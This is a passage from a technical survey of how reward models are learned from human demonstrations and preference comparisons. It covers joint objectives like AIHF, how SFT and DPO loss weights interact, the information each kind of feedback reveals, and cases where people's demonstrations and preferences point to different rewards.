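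maximize w₁ × (average of log π_r(y | x) over the written answers) + (average of log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) over the preference answers),

where π_r is the policy that maximizes the expected reward r minus the KL penalty.

The demonstrations affect the reward through the constraint on π_r, which requires the policy to be the best one for some reward. Training can therefore make the written answers more probable only by finding a reward under which a good policy would produce them, and the same reward also has to fit the raters' choices. Li and colleagues leave the loss coefficient w₁ to the designer and tried several values in a simplified version called Direct AIHF.

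Their statistical argument is that a reward estimated from both sources has a smaller error than one estimated from preference answers alone. Suppose, for example, that every question has two possible answers, the better one has a reward 1 higher, and the reference model gives both the same probability. Writers and raters then choose between the same two answers. If β is 1 for both groups, each picks the better answer 73% of the time. An estimate of the reward gap from 100 preference answers has a standard error of about 0.23, and adding 300 written answers cuts it to 0.11.

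The argument gives both sources the same β, but pooling the data reduces the error only if the learner knows roughly how noisy each source is. Suppose the writers were in a hurry and their true β_D is 0.1, so only 52.5% of their answers are the better one. A learner that still assumes β = 1 for everyone will estimate the gap at about 0.31 instead of 1, with a standard error of 0.10. This estimate varies less than the one from preference answers alone, but it is much further from the truth.

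Li and colleagues tested AIHF on language models from the Pythia and Mistral families and on simulated robots in MuJoCo. The ICLR version, *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* (2025), reports that AIHF beat existing methods by large margins, especially when there was much more of one kind of data than of the other. This fits the statistical argument, because a reward model fitted only to scarce preference data has a large error, and demonstrations then help most.

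### Learning a reward from written answers alone

The demonstration half of the AIHF objective can also be used alone, as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), some of whom also worked on AIHF, develop it for language models in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*. They model the writer as giving answer y with probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / κ), and look for the reward that makes the written answers most probable. This is the Boltzmann choice model with β_D = 1/κ and a choice set of every possible answer, except that each answer is also weighted by its probability under the reference model.

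The learner never needs to compute the sum over every possible answer. The direction in which it should change the reward is

(1/κ) × (gradient of the reward of the written answer − average gradient of the reward of the model's own answers).

The learner can estimate the average by having the current model answer the same question. It raises the reward of the written answer relative to the model's answer, improves the policy under the new reward, and repeats these steps with new answers from the improved policy until they resemble the written ones.

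*Getting More Juice* gives an example in which this differs from imitation. A question has three possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of one third, and the only demonstration is the third answer. SFT moves all the probability to the third answer. If the reward must lie between 0 and R, inverse reinforcement learning gives the third answer a probability of exp(R/κ) / (2 + exp(R/κ)). With R = 2 and κ = 1 that is 79%, and each of the other answers gets about 11%, so the result still partly reflects the reference model.

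This difference arises because the reward is limited. If r could take any value, the learner could keep raising the reward of the third answer without limit, and the policy would end up the same as under SFT. More generally, every policy is optimal under some reward, as long as the reference model gives every answer some probability, so the two methods have the same solution when the reward is unrestricted. Any practical advantage has to come from restrictions on the reward model or from the way training proceeds, such as the repeated comparison with the model's own mistakes.

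There is some evidence of such an advantage. Li, Li and colleagues trained models on only the preferred answers from a dataset of preference pairs. On test pairs, the SFT model gave the rejected answers a higher probability than the preferred ones, while the models trained by inverse reinforcement learning distinguished them correctly. The average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard's benchmarks, which test knowledge and reasoning, rose from 59.47% to 61.03%.

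Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, went further and asked whether a model could be trained without explicit preferences. In each round, their program pairs every demonstrated answer with one from the current model and labels the demonstrated answer as better. It fits a reward model to these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, then trains the policy on that reward. The labels resemble the automatic ones that Ibarz and colleagues used in Atari, but the program generates new pairs in every round, so the demonstrations are compared with the model's latest answers as it improves.

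The experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and used the UltraChat dialogue dataset as demonstrations. The reward models were scored on RewardBench, where a model must pick the better of two answers and guessing would score about 50%.

| RewardBench category | SFT model | Reward model after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
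| Chat | 37.3% | 79.6% |
| Hard chat | 50.1% | 62.7% |
| Safety | 62.2% | 48.9% |
| Reasoning | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Average | 55.9% | 69.8% |

The policy also improved, raising its average on the Open LLM Leaderboard from 60.0% to 62.8% and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 5.37 to 6.60. SPIN, an earlier method that applies DPO to similar pairs, reached 6.16 on MT-Bench after one round but fell to 3.29 after two.

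The decline in safety to the level of guessing shows a weakness of learning without comparisons. A demonstration shows a good answer, so the bad answers in the training pairs come only from the current model. If that model rarely gives dangerous answers to the questions in the dataset, the reward model has few examples from which to learn to recognize them. With comparisons, a developer can ask raters to judge any two answers, including a dangerous one and a refusal.

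A second experiment used a summarization dataset and a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. The 10,000 demonstrations were summaries by a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained on human preference data. GPT-4 compared the two models' summaries, and the smaller model's win rate rose from 24% after SFT to 33% with Zeng and colleagues' method. This does not show that human preferences are unnecessary, because they had already shaped the demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues compared their method only with others that use demonstrations alone, and they name combining it with RLHF as future work.

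### Why a loss coefficient is not a noise estimate

Most joint training of language models uses a simpler form of Li and colleagues' objective. If the learner writes the reward as κ log(π / π_ref), as DPO does, the constraint holds automatically and the objective turns into

total loss = DPO loss + w₁ × SFT loss.

When an imitation term is added to a preference loss, its coefficient sets the weight on demonstrations. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, use the equivalent form λ × DPO loss + (1 − λ) × SFT loss. *Keepace.ai* (2026), a report on a 27-billion-parameter model for sports and health, describes running SFT first and then adding a similar term to the DPO loss, which imitates the preferred answer of each pair. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) describes,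 merges the two stages into one and does not use a reference model.

The same value of w₁ can make the demonstrations dominate training or hardly matter, depending on how the program adds up the loss, so w₁ alone is not a reliable measure of how far the developer trusts the writers. For example, suppose a batch has two preference pairs and two written answers, one of 100 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) and one of 900. Let w₁ be 1 and κ be 0.1, the value in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026).

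The push on an answer is the rate at which the total loss falls as log π(y | x) for that answer rises. DPO papers usually compute log π(y | x) as a sum over tokens, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* does. With that sum, the push on each preferred answer at the start of DPO training is κ/2 divided by the number of pairs, which is 0.025. The push on a written answer depends on how its loss is averaged.

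| How the program computes the SFT loss | Push on the 100-token answer | Push on the 900-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over tokens, average over answers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average over the tokens of each answer, then over answers | 0.005 | 0.0006 |
| Average over all tokens in the batch | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With the same people, data and w₁, the written answers get 20 times the push of the preferred answers under the sum, but one twenty-fifth of it under the average over the batch. Fernando and colleagues sum over tokens, while *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025) averages over all the tokens in a batch. A developer who copies a coefficient from one program to another without checking which convention each uses can be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

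Answer length also affects a writer's influence, regardless of how reliable she is. When the program averages within each answer, each token in the short answer gets nine times the weight of a token in the long one. If the most careful experts write the longest answers, their tokens count least. Under the other two conventions, tokens in both answers get equal weight, but the long answer contributes nine times as many to the gradient, so writing longer answers gives a writer more influence.

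Dataset size also matters, because Fernando and colleagues average within each source, as MAVRL does. If the tax company has 1,000 written answers and 10,000 preference pairs, each written answer has ten times the weight of a pair at w₁ = 1. The company can correct for this by setting w₁ in proportion to the ratio of the two dataset sizes, but must then change it whenever it buys more data.

The balance also shifts during training, even when w₁ is fixed. The push from a preference pair shrinks as the model learns to separate the two answers, falling from 0.025 to about 0.0024 when the argument of σ in the DPO loss reaches 3. The push from the demonstrations stays constant. With averaging over the batch, the preference pairs begin with 25 times the push of the demonstrations and end with little more than twice as much.

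Even a coefficient that allows for all of this does not replace β. In the case of the hurried writers, the learner estimated a reward gap of 1 as 0.31 because it used a β_D of 1 when the true value was 0.1. If the designer counts each written answer as a tenth of a preference answer, the estimate rises only to 0.77, because the learner still treats each written answer as a careful choice. With β_D set to 0.1, the estimate would centre on 1, because a writer that unreliable would choose the better answer 52.5% of the time when the gap is 1. To remove the error with a loss coefficient alone, the designer would have to set it to zero and discard the demonstrations.

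### Setting the coefficient automatically

Fernando and colleagues treat λ as a statement of what the developer wants, rather than deriving it from the reliability of the data. For each λ, the model that minimizes the combined loss cannot improve on either objective without getting worse on the other. Computing both losses at every step takes much more memory, because the program has to keep two sets of intermediate results. Their contribution is ALRIGHT, an algorithm that saves this memory by updating the model at each step on a preference pair with probability λ and on a written answer otherwise. On average, these updates optimize the same objective as the combined loss, and they prove that the algorithm converges to the trade-off that λ specifies.

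A variant called MAXRIGHT chooses which of the two objectives to train on next based on the state of training, rather than at random. This helps when one objective lags behind, but it does not measure how noisy the writers or raters are. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the two methods beat sequential training by up to 3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by up to 31% in the rate at which GPT-4 Turbo preferred their answers. These are the best cases and reveal little about the typical gain.

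More recent work adapts the weight on demonstrations relative to reinforcement learning. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) uses the loss α × (reinforcement learning loss) + β × (SFT loss), where β is a loss coefficient, not a rationality coefficient. The model attempts each question several times, and a program checks whether each attempt contains the correct answer. The fraction that succeed determines both coefficients, so the weight on a demonstration can differ between questions. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* also adjusts the weight on demonstrations during training.

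The success rate is a good signal for mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. It measures what the model can already do, so it is a sensible basis for deciding whether the model needs an example. A company that collects opinions about tax advice has no such check. It could ask raters to compare the model's answers with the experts' and use the win rate instead, but the win rate would include the raters' noise, and the company would be using preference answers to weight the demonstrations against those same answers.

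Another line of work removes the coefficient by changing the objective. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists unified fine-tuning among the remedies for forgetting between stages. This method combines imitation and preference learning in a single objective with an implicit reward. A single objective still contains a weighting, as do the common forms for robots and games.

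### The case for keeping the stages apart

Joint training has not replaced the sequence of SFT followed by preference training. *WildTrace* (2026) describes SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical components of a modern recipe, with DPO usually after SFT. *Value Drifts* (2025) gives the standard justification that preference training is more stable and produces a better model overall when it follows SFT. A plausible reason is that comparisons are informative when both answers are reasonable attempts, which a model seldom produces before it has learned to answer questions. Ibarz and colleagues had their Atari agents imitate demonstrations first for the same reason.

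The sequence is also easier to manage because a developer can test the SFT model before paying for comparisons of its answers, and can rerun the preference stage without repeating the imitation stage. Choosing κ is a weighting decision, as the tax example showed, but the developer can try several values from the same SFT model and look at the results.

Fernando and colleagues prove that sequential training can leave a gap to the best combined loss that does not shrink however long both stages run. Their theorem is too narrow to refute this practice. It concerns DPO followed by SFT, whereas the usual order is the reverse, and the proof constructs datasets with this property without showing that they are common. A developer who wants the model that raters like best, among those close to the SFT model, is also not trying to minimize the combined loss, so the gap need not matter to them.

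Their argument about the KL penalty is harder to answer. In the preference stage, the penalty keeps the model close to the SFT model on the questions in the preference data, but it does not directly protect answers to other questions. If the tax company's raters compare only answers about income tax, training can change how the model answers questions about inheritance tax, and the loss will not reflect the change. Lowering the learning rate or raising κ limits the damage, but also limits what the model learns from the raters. An imitation term on the original written answers directly protects answers to the questions missing from the preference data. The term in *Keepace.ai* would not, because it imitates only the preferred answers in the preference data and so covers the same questions as the DPO loss.

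## Which source reveals more per item

Anyone who sets a β, a loss coefficient or a KL penalty takes some view of how much one demonstration reveals about the reward compared with one preference answer. Palan and colleagues start with demonstrations because they expect a single preference answer to reveal little. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, however, proves that comparisons can narrow down the reward further than demonstrations can. Both claims can be true because the first is about the first few items and the second is about an unlimited supply. Both claims also depend on how noisy people are.

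### The one-bit limit

Information gain is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus a nonnegative amount, so it can't exceed that uncertainty. With two possible answers, the limit is one bit. Bıyık and colleagues add a third answer, "about equal", which raises the limit to 1.58 bits.

By the same reasoning, a demonstration can reveal at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of options, in bits. The limit is 3.6 bits for a choice among 12 routes, and about 32 bits for a drive with 20 junctions and three turnings at each. Neither kind of feedback can reveal more than the learner has left to learn. These limits apply to the average over all possible responses, and a single surprising response can change the learner's beliefs by more.

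These limits are a poor guide to how much either source actually reveals. A question yields a full bit only if the learner thinks both answers are equally likely and the reward determines which one the person gives. A demonstration usually falls far short of its limit too, because many of the options differ in ways unrelated to the reward. If a driver is equally likely to use either lane whatever she wants, her choice of lane doubles the number of possible drives but reveals nothing about the reward.

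### Twelve routes and four hypotheses

An invented example shows how little one demonstration or one pairwise preference can reveal about the reward. A driver has 12 routes to the office, and the system assigns equal probability to four possible rewards. Each reward makes a different route the favourite, worth g more than each of the other 11. The system can either record one drive or ask the driver which of two possible favourites is better.

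Write x for exp(βg). Under any of the four rewards, the driver takes her favourite with probability x / (x + 11) and each other route with probability 1 / (x + 11). Eight of the routes are nobody's favourite. They have the same probability under all four rewards, so a drive along one of them leaves the system where it started, with 2 bits of uncertainty. With probability (x + 3) / (x + 11) she takes one of the four possible favourites. The reward that favours this route then has probability x / (x + 3), and the other three have 1 / (x + 3) each. Subtracting the uncertainty that remains gives

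gain from the demonstration = (x + 3)/(x + 11) × [2 − log₂(x + 3) + x log₂(x)/(x + 3)].

Suppose the question is about routes 1 and 2. If one of them is her favourite, she picks it with probability p = x / (x + 1). If her favourite is route 3 or 4, she has no preference and picks at random. The system expects a 50–50 answer, which is one bit of uncertainty. Half the time the answer is pure chance, and the other half it still contains h(p) bits of noise, so

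gain from the question = 1 − ½ − ½h(p) = ½(1 − h(p)), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| βg | Drives along a route that reveals nothing | Gain from the demonstration (bits) | Gain from the question (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 58% | 0.071 | 0.080 |
| 4 | 12% | 1.424 | 0.435 |

The question reveals more than the demonstration until βg reaches about 1.2. A noisy driver mostly takes one of the eight routes that reveal nothing, while the system can leave those routes out of its question. A reliable driver usually takes her favourite route, which distinguishes all four rewards, while the question distinguishes only two of them. With a perfectly reliable driver, the demonstration yields 2 bits and the question yields half a bit.

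The crossing point depends on how many routes are uninformative. With six routes in total, the demonstration reveals more than the comparison at every noise level, but with 100 it reveals less until βg is about 3.5. Ghosal and colleagues, who found that the better source depends on β, constructed a more general example of the same effect. Their options fall into N groups, and two rewards that disagree about one group assign equal values to everything outside it. Only one option in N can therefore help distinguish the two rewards, but a comparison can pair the two most informative options.

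People are seldom equally reliable at demonstrating and answering questions. If the driver answers questions with β_P g = 4 but demonstrates with β_D g = 1, an answer reveals six times as much as a drive. A drive would reveal as much as an answer if β_D g were about 2.1, even though her driving would still be less reliable than her answers.

### What an unlimited supply of comparisons can do

The example covers only a single item. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* examines how far each source could narrow down the reward with unlimited data. Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher who already knows the answer should choose examples for a learner. The paper takes β to infinity, so that people never make mistakes and each choice becomes an inequality requiring the chosen trajectory's reward to be at least as high as the rejected one's. The remaining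 uncertainty is the volume of the set of reward weights that satisfy every inequality.

Demonstrations establish that the best trajectories from each starting point are at least as good as any others from there. Comparisons can establish this too, one pair at a time, and can also rank two trajectories when neither is the best or when they have different starting points. The set of rewards consistent with unlimited comparisons therefore lies inside the set consistent with unlimited demonstrations, and has a smaller volume. The paper proves that the same relationship holds between comparisons and corrections, and between comparisons and emergency stops.

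Suppose a driver ranks four routes from best to worst, and the system has to find out which of the 24 possible rankings is hers. One perfect demonstration reveals her favourite, which leaves 6 possible rankings. Further demonstrations of the same commute don't narrow these down. One perfect comparison leaves 12 rankings and a second can leave 6, so two comparisons can narrow the rankings as much as one demonstration. Five well-chosen comparisons are always enough to find the full ranking.

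The theorem assumes that the teacher can use any pair of trajectories. Somebody would have to produce the bad ones, and a person would have to compare, say, a drive from home with a drive from the airport. The theorem also assumes that the demonstrations leave a set of possible rewards with nonzero volume, over which at least one ranking is still undecided. This excludes ties for first place. If routes 1 and 2 are equally good and a perfect driver demonstrates both, the system learns that they tie. The theorem's comparisons never establish the tie because they only rank unequal trajectories.

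The assumption that people make no mistakes matters most. If a driver follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and her four routes are worth 2, 1, 0 and 0, she takes them on 61%, 22%, 8% and 8% of her drives. After enough drives, the system can infer that she prefers route 2 to route 3. If it knows β, it can also calculate by how much, using the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. Unlimited comparisons of the same four routes would reveal only the same differences. So for trajectories with a common starting point, comparisons lose their advantage when demonstrators make Boltzmann mistakes, because the mistakes reveal how the worse options rank. Comparisons still have an advantage across different starting points. This argument requires a great many drives and a correct noise model, so it is no more practical than the theorem.

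Neither demonstrations nor preferences can reveal the value of a feature that never varies. If every route in town has the same number of traffic lights, no number of drives or answers about those routes will show whether the driver minds the lights. The paper proves a general version of this and concludes that a teacher should collect feedback in several environments.

### What the machine-teaching experiments show

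The paper tested small budgets on one small grid with two features. For each kind of feedback, it drew between 1 and 20 items at random, measured the share of possible reward weights that remained consistent with them, and repeated this 100 times. Demonstrations left the smallest share at every budget. Even a single demonstration left a very small share, because it shows the best action in each state along the way and so produces many inequalities, while a comparison produces one. Comparisons caught up slowly and came close only at around 15 items.

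The paper describes comparisons as overtaking demonstrations as the budget grows, but the measured volumes never cross. The test is also easy because it has only two features, so the only unknown that matters is a direction in a plane. With more features, one demonstration would probably leave more uncertainty for comparisons to resolve.

Jeon and colleagues come closer to observing the crossing. In their grid worlds, comparisons revealed more in total than demonstrations over ten rounds. Their learner chose each request by its information gain, so the difference from the results with random draws suggests that comparisons must be chosen well to reveal more than demonstrations.

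The main experiments in the machine-teaching paper compare feedback items chosen by a teaching algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), with the same number of items drawn at random. HSCOT lists every inequality that feedback could produce in the training environments. It picks the environments that together cover the list, then the items within them that add the most new inequalities. The experiments used two families of 50 grids, one with lava for the agent to avoid, and held back a fifth of the grids to measure regret.

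With HSCOT, rewards learned from demonstrations alone or from comparisons alone had zero regret on the held-out grids in one family and almost none in the other. Comparisons required more environments than demonstrations, with averages of 6.3 versus 4.3 in the plain grids and 7.5 versus 5.5 in the lava grids. With random items, demonstrations did comparatively well, but comparisons did worse than emergency stops in the lava grids because two random trajectories rarely differ in how much lava they touch.

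These results show that either source can be sufficient when a teacher selects the items. They don't show that one demonstration reveals as much as one preference, since HSCOT keeps adding items until it has covered every inequality. The teacher also knows the true reward. A learner trying to discover the reward will waste some questions because it has to choose them based on its current beliefs. The paper leaves noisy human feedback to future work.

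### Six kinds of simulated feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* compares the sources by how well an agent performs after training on them. Its authors simulated six kinds of feedback:

- ratings from 1 to 10;
- comparisons of two clips;
- demonstrations;
- corrections, where an expert improves on a given clip;
- descriptions, which give a score to a whole cluster of similar situations and actions;
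- descriptive preferences, which compare two such clusters.

They generated 10,000 items for each kind of feedback, using clips of up to 50 steps, and trained a separate reward model on each kind. They then trained agents on each learned reward in ten environments: six simulated walking or swimming robots, a robot arm and three motorway driving tasks. Because every kind had the same number of items, the results compare them per item.

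With error-free feedback, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did so for Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons in all the environments, which counts against treating comparisons as the natural default. However, reducing the number of items hurt comparisons less than ratings and descriptions. The machine-teaching paper would suggest the opposite, since comparisons are weakest there when items are few.

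The way the study uses demonstrations partly explains this. It pairs each one with a clip of random behaviour and trains the reward model to prefer the demonstration. This turns each demonstration into a two-way comparison, usually an easy one, so the one-bit limit applies to it as well. A method that compared each demonstration with everything else the expert could have done might extract more information from it. The researchers also gave the pairwise preferences some advantage by removing pairs whose rewards were nearly equal.

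To simulate mistakes, the researchers added random noise to the true reward and swapped the order of a pair whenever the noise reversed which item had the higher reward. For demonstrations, they added noise to the recorded states and actions without running the task again. In the paper, β is the size of this noise, so a larger β means less reliable feedback. As noise increased, rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost much of their correlation with the true reward, while those learned from descriptions were more stable. Rewards learned from demonstrations started with a lower correlation and lost less of it.

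This doesn't show that people's demonstrations are robust to noise, because the simulated errors don't accumulate. A person who steers badly at one moment ends up somewhere else and has to continue from there. There is also no reason to think a given noise setting represents the same degree of carelessness in demonstrating and comparing.

A learned reward's correlation with the true reward was a poor guide to how well agents performed. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, agents trained on rewards from demonstrations performed nearly as well as the expert, although those rewards correlated weakly with the true one. On Ant, rewards that correlated well produced mediocre agents. Bits of information therefore measure how much an item reveals about the reward, but not how much it helps an agent.

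### The worst case instead of the average

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, value feedback by what the system can do with it. Each item leaves a set of rewards possible, and several items leave the overlap of their sets, R. The system then has to choose something, x, such as a policy, and L(r, x) is the loss from that choice if r is the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli define the uninformativeness of the feedback as

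I = the smallest value over x of [the largest L(r, x) over all r in R].

The quantity I is the loss that the learner can't rule out even when it makes the most cautious choice. If the learner can request more feedback, it favours the item that reduces I the most under the least helpful response. That guaranteed reduction is the worst-case counterpart of information gain.

An example with a simulated person, Alice, illustrates the measure. The task is to estimate how much more she values one driving policy than another. After six error-free items (one demonstration and five comparisons), the difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The cautious estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which is wrong by at most 0.82. The true difference is 0.39. A system that picked any one of the possible rewards arbitrarily could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

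For the 12 routes and a driver who makes no mistakes, the worst-case measure ranks the sources differently at different stages. The system's goal is to choose her route, and it may choose at random among those that could be her favourite.

| Feedback so far | Rewards still possible | Worst-case expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.75g |
| One question | 3 | 0.67g |
| Two questions | 2 | 0.50g |
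| Three questions | 1 | 0 |
| One demonstration | 1 | 0 |

One demonstration is as useful as three comparisons. The first comparison alone guarantees almost no benefit, and most of the benefit comes with the last. A different loss could change which source is more useful. In the example with 24 rankings, a perfect demonstration gives the system all the information it needs on a normal day. When the driver's favourite route is closed, however, the system needs to know her second choice, which it can learn only from comparisons or from a demonstration on such a day.

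The worst-case measure handles noise less well. Lazzati and Metelli assume that an imperfect demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best by at most t. If t is less than g, the drive still identifies her favourite. Once t reaches g, the drive rules out none of the four rewards and its guaranteed value drops to zero, even if she takes her favourite route nine times out of ten. The information gain from that drive would still be substantial. The worst-case measure therefore suits a designer who can put a firm upper limit on the size of people's mistakes and for whom a wrong reward would be harmful.

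### The measurement that would decide it

All of these results come from simulation or from assumptions about people, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* calls for studies with people to find realistic noise levels for each kind of feedback. The seven-person study by Ghosal and colleagues can't show which source reveals more under ordinary conditions, because its demonstrations were designed to be hard.

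A decisive study would have the same people demonstrate and compare on the same task, using the controls and screens of the planned system. The learner would fit one reward to a person's first few demonstrations and another to the same number of their comparisons, then use each reward to predict that person's unseen choices. The average increase in the log probability (base 2) of those choices, per item added, would measure how many bits an item reveals. The unseen choices should include both demonstrations and comparisons, since a reward fitted to comparisons has an advantage in predicting more of them. The researchers should repeat the measurement with different numbers of items, because the source that reveals more after one item may reveal less after twenty. Recording how long each item takes would also allow a comparison per dollar.

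In the 12-route example, it would be enough to know how often a driver picks her favourite over an ordinary route when asked, and how often she drives it. If she picks it 98% of the time, β_P g is 4, and one of her drives reveals more than one of her answers only if she takes her favourite route on more than about 43% of her drives.

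## When people's demonstrations and preferences point to different rewards

Comparing demonstrations and preferences by how many bits each item reveals assumes that both describe the same reward and differ only in noise. If that assumption holds, contradictions between them average out as data accumulate. But a person may consistently demonstrate something other than what she prefers, for example because of habit or awkward controls. No choice of weight averages out this error, because every further demonstration repeats it.

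Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence that what people demonstrate can differ from what they want, but expect demonstrations to help anyway, as long as preference questions follow. Their model still treats the difference as noise, with a fixed β_D.

### Why more demonstrations can make the error worse

Suppose a company wants to know how its automated car should drive for a particular customer. The learner considers two hypotheses: she values a brisk drive more than a gentle one by an amount g, or she values a gentle drive more by the same amount. She actually wants to be driven gently, but out of habit she drives briskly on 80% of her own trips.

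Under the Boltzmann model, each brisk trip adds β_D g to the log-odds that she wants a brisk drive, and each gentle trip subtracts the same amount. After n trips, the expected log-odds are

n × β_D g × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.6 n β_D g.

This is positive for every positive β_D, and it grows with n. If β_D g is 0.1, the learner gives the wrong hypothesis a probability of about 65% after 10 trips and 99.8% after 100. If β_D is a tenth as large, the probability still reaches 99.8%, but after 1,000 trips. Boltzmann noise could not have this effect, because a Boltzmann demonstrator picks the better of two options at least half the time, whatever her β.

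Preference answers can delay the error. Suppose the customer answers 20 questions, picks the gentle drive in 15 of them, and β_P g is 1. Her answers subtract 10 from the log-odds. If the car records ten commutes a week, her driving cancels that reduction in about four months.

Estimating the coefficients from the same data can make the problem worse. The contradiction has two possible explanations: the driver wants gentle drives but drives at random (β_D = 0), or she wants brisk drives but answers at random (β_P = 0). After 30 trips, 24 of them brisk, the second explanation fits the data about 24 times better, because the trips are more numerous and more consistent than her answers. Calibration feedback helps only if her habit of driving briskly persists when she drives for an artificial reward. If she can drop the habit on request, her estimated β_D will be high, and the learner will give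 her ordinary driving even more weight.

### Evidence that people want something other than what they do

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), Basu, Yang and colleagues asked 15 people to drive a simulator along a 9.6-mile track. In a later session, the same people rode as passengers in four automated cars. One replayed their own driving with different scenery, one was aggressive, one was defensive and one copied another participant's driving. They rated each car on seven-point scales without knowing that one of the styles was their own.

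Overall, participants preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). The difference was significant on only two of the four driving tasks, and on one of the others the average favourite was more aggressive than the participants' own driving. The test also seems to treat about 60 choices by 15 people as independent. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the way people drive can differ from the way they prefer to be driven, but weak evidence of the size of the difference. On each task, at least 80% of participants preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but around half or more were wrong about which style that was.

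The participants may have driven the way they wanted to drive. Basu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred lower speeds when someone else was in control. A person may want one driving style as a driver and another as a passenger, in which case the demonstrations and the preferences are both accurate, but about different rewards. Setting β_D low would then improve the automated car's behavior, but it would wrongly model a careful driver as a careless one.

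Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, studied choices under risk. In one task, people worked with a robot arm to stack cups. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. In a laboratory study, the ten participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials. A Boltzmann model that uses average points gives the unstable tower a probability of at least one half at every β. It comes closest to the participants' behavior at β = 0, where it treats their consistent choice of the stable tower as random.

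Kwon and colleagues instead used cumulative prospect theory, which models how people distort gains, losses and probabilities. For example, if people perceive a gain of R points as R^0.88, the stable tower is worth 14 to them. The unstable one is worth 60 if it stands, or 12 on average, so they prefer the stable tower even if they judge the probabilities correctly. Prospect theory has more parameters than the Boltzmann model, so some of its better fit to the choices is to be expected. But the Boltzmann model cannot explain why a steady majority chooses the option with the lower average reward.

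It is debatable whether this is a bias. One point is little to give up for certainty, and a person who prefers certainty could reasonably want the robot to choose it too.

The risk results count against preferences as well as demonstrations. In another of Kwon and colleagues' tasks, 30 people answered survey questions about whether to stop or accelerate at a yellow light. Most chose to stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and accelerating was better on average. These were choices between two options, much like preference answers. Showing people finished trajectories would remove the uncertainty, but they might then approve of a risky choice only because it happened to turn out well.

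### When a bias helps

If the learner knows how a person's behaviour departs from what would maximise her reward, it can correct for the difference. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion, and measured how much probability a learner assigned to the true reward after seeing a demonstration.

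A learner that modeled biased demonstrators as Boltzmann choosers with β = 10 could do worse than one that ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The Boltzmann learner infers that the two rewards are nearly equal. A learner given the type of bias but not its exact strength often did much better.

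Some biased people revealed more about their rewards than perfectly rational people did, if the learner had the right model of them. In a simulated merging task with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same way under all four, so her driving revealed almost nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if she valued speed highly enough and merged otherwise, which revealed about 1 bit of the possible 2.

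The Boltzmann model probably did harm in Chan and colleagues' experiments partly because they assumed a high β, since Ghosal and colleagues reduced regret under some of the same biases by fitting β. But lowering β only makes the learner discount biased demonstrations, whereas a correct model of the bias can justify giving them more weight than a rational person's demonstrations. All of this evidence comes from simulations, and only a designer who knows the bias precisely can use the extra information in biased demonstrations.

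### When the preference answers are the biased source

Raters may miss a flaw that an expert would avoid. Suppose a company asks people with no training in tax to compare answers to tax questions. In each of 200 pairs, the answers are identical except that one contains a legal error. The raters can't tell, so they split 100 to 100. With β_P = 1, the learner estimates the weight of a legal error at 0, with a standard error of 0.14. It would get this result even if an expert would put the weight at −2. Hiring more raters with the same background would shrink the standard error but leave the estimate near 0.

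Raters may also favour surface features such as length or neat layout. If the answers with errors tend to be longer, and the learner has no separate feature for length, it can learn to reward errors. Experts leave the errors out of the answers they write, so nobody has to spot them in a comparison. In this case the company should rely on the demonstrations for legal accuracy, however noisy they are in other ways.

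Preferences can also produce a misleading reward when nobody is biased. Baur and colleagues found that, on a grid, a reward learned from pairwise preferences can be high for squares that trajectories often pass through, even if those squares aren't the best ones. Demonstrations gave confident estimates along the expert's path but left the reward undetermined in large regions. Two rewards fitted separately may therefore look different only because each source lacks information that the other provides.

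### Options that the person never had

A learner that assumes the wrong choice set can also infer a conflict where there is none, as with the driver who knew of only two of her four routes.

Awkward controls have the same effect. Suppose a woman wants to teach a robot arm to carry a cup upright, but the joystick only lets her hold it at a tilt of 20, 30 or 40 degrees, so she demonstrates 20. With β_D = 1, the learner considers two hypotheses, that each 10 degrees of tilt lowers the reward by 1 or that it raises the reward by 1.

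| Tilts that the learner assumes she could have shown | Conclusion from one demonstration |
|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40 (correct) | 7.4 to 1 that she dislikes tilt |
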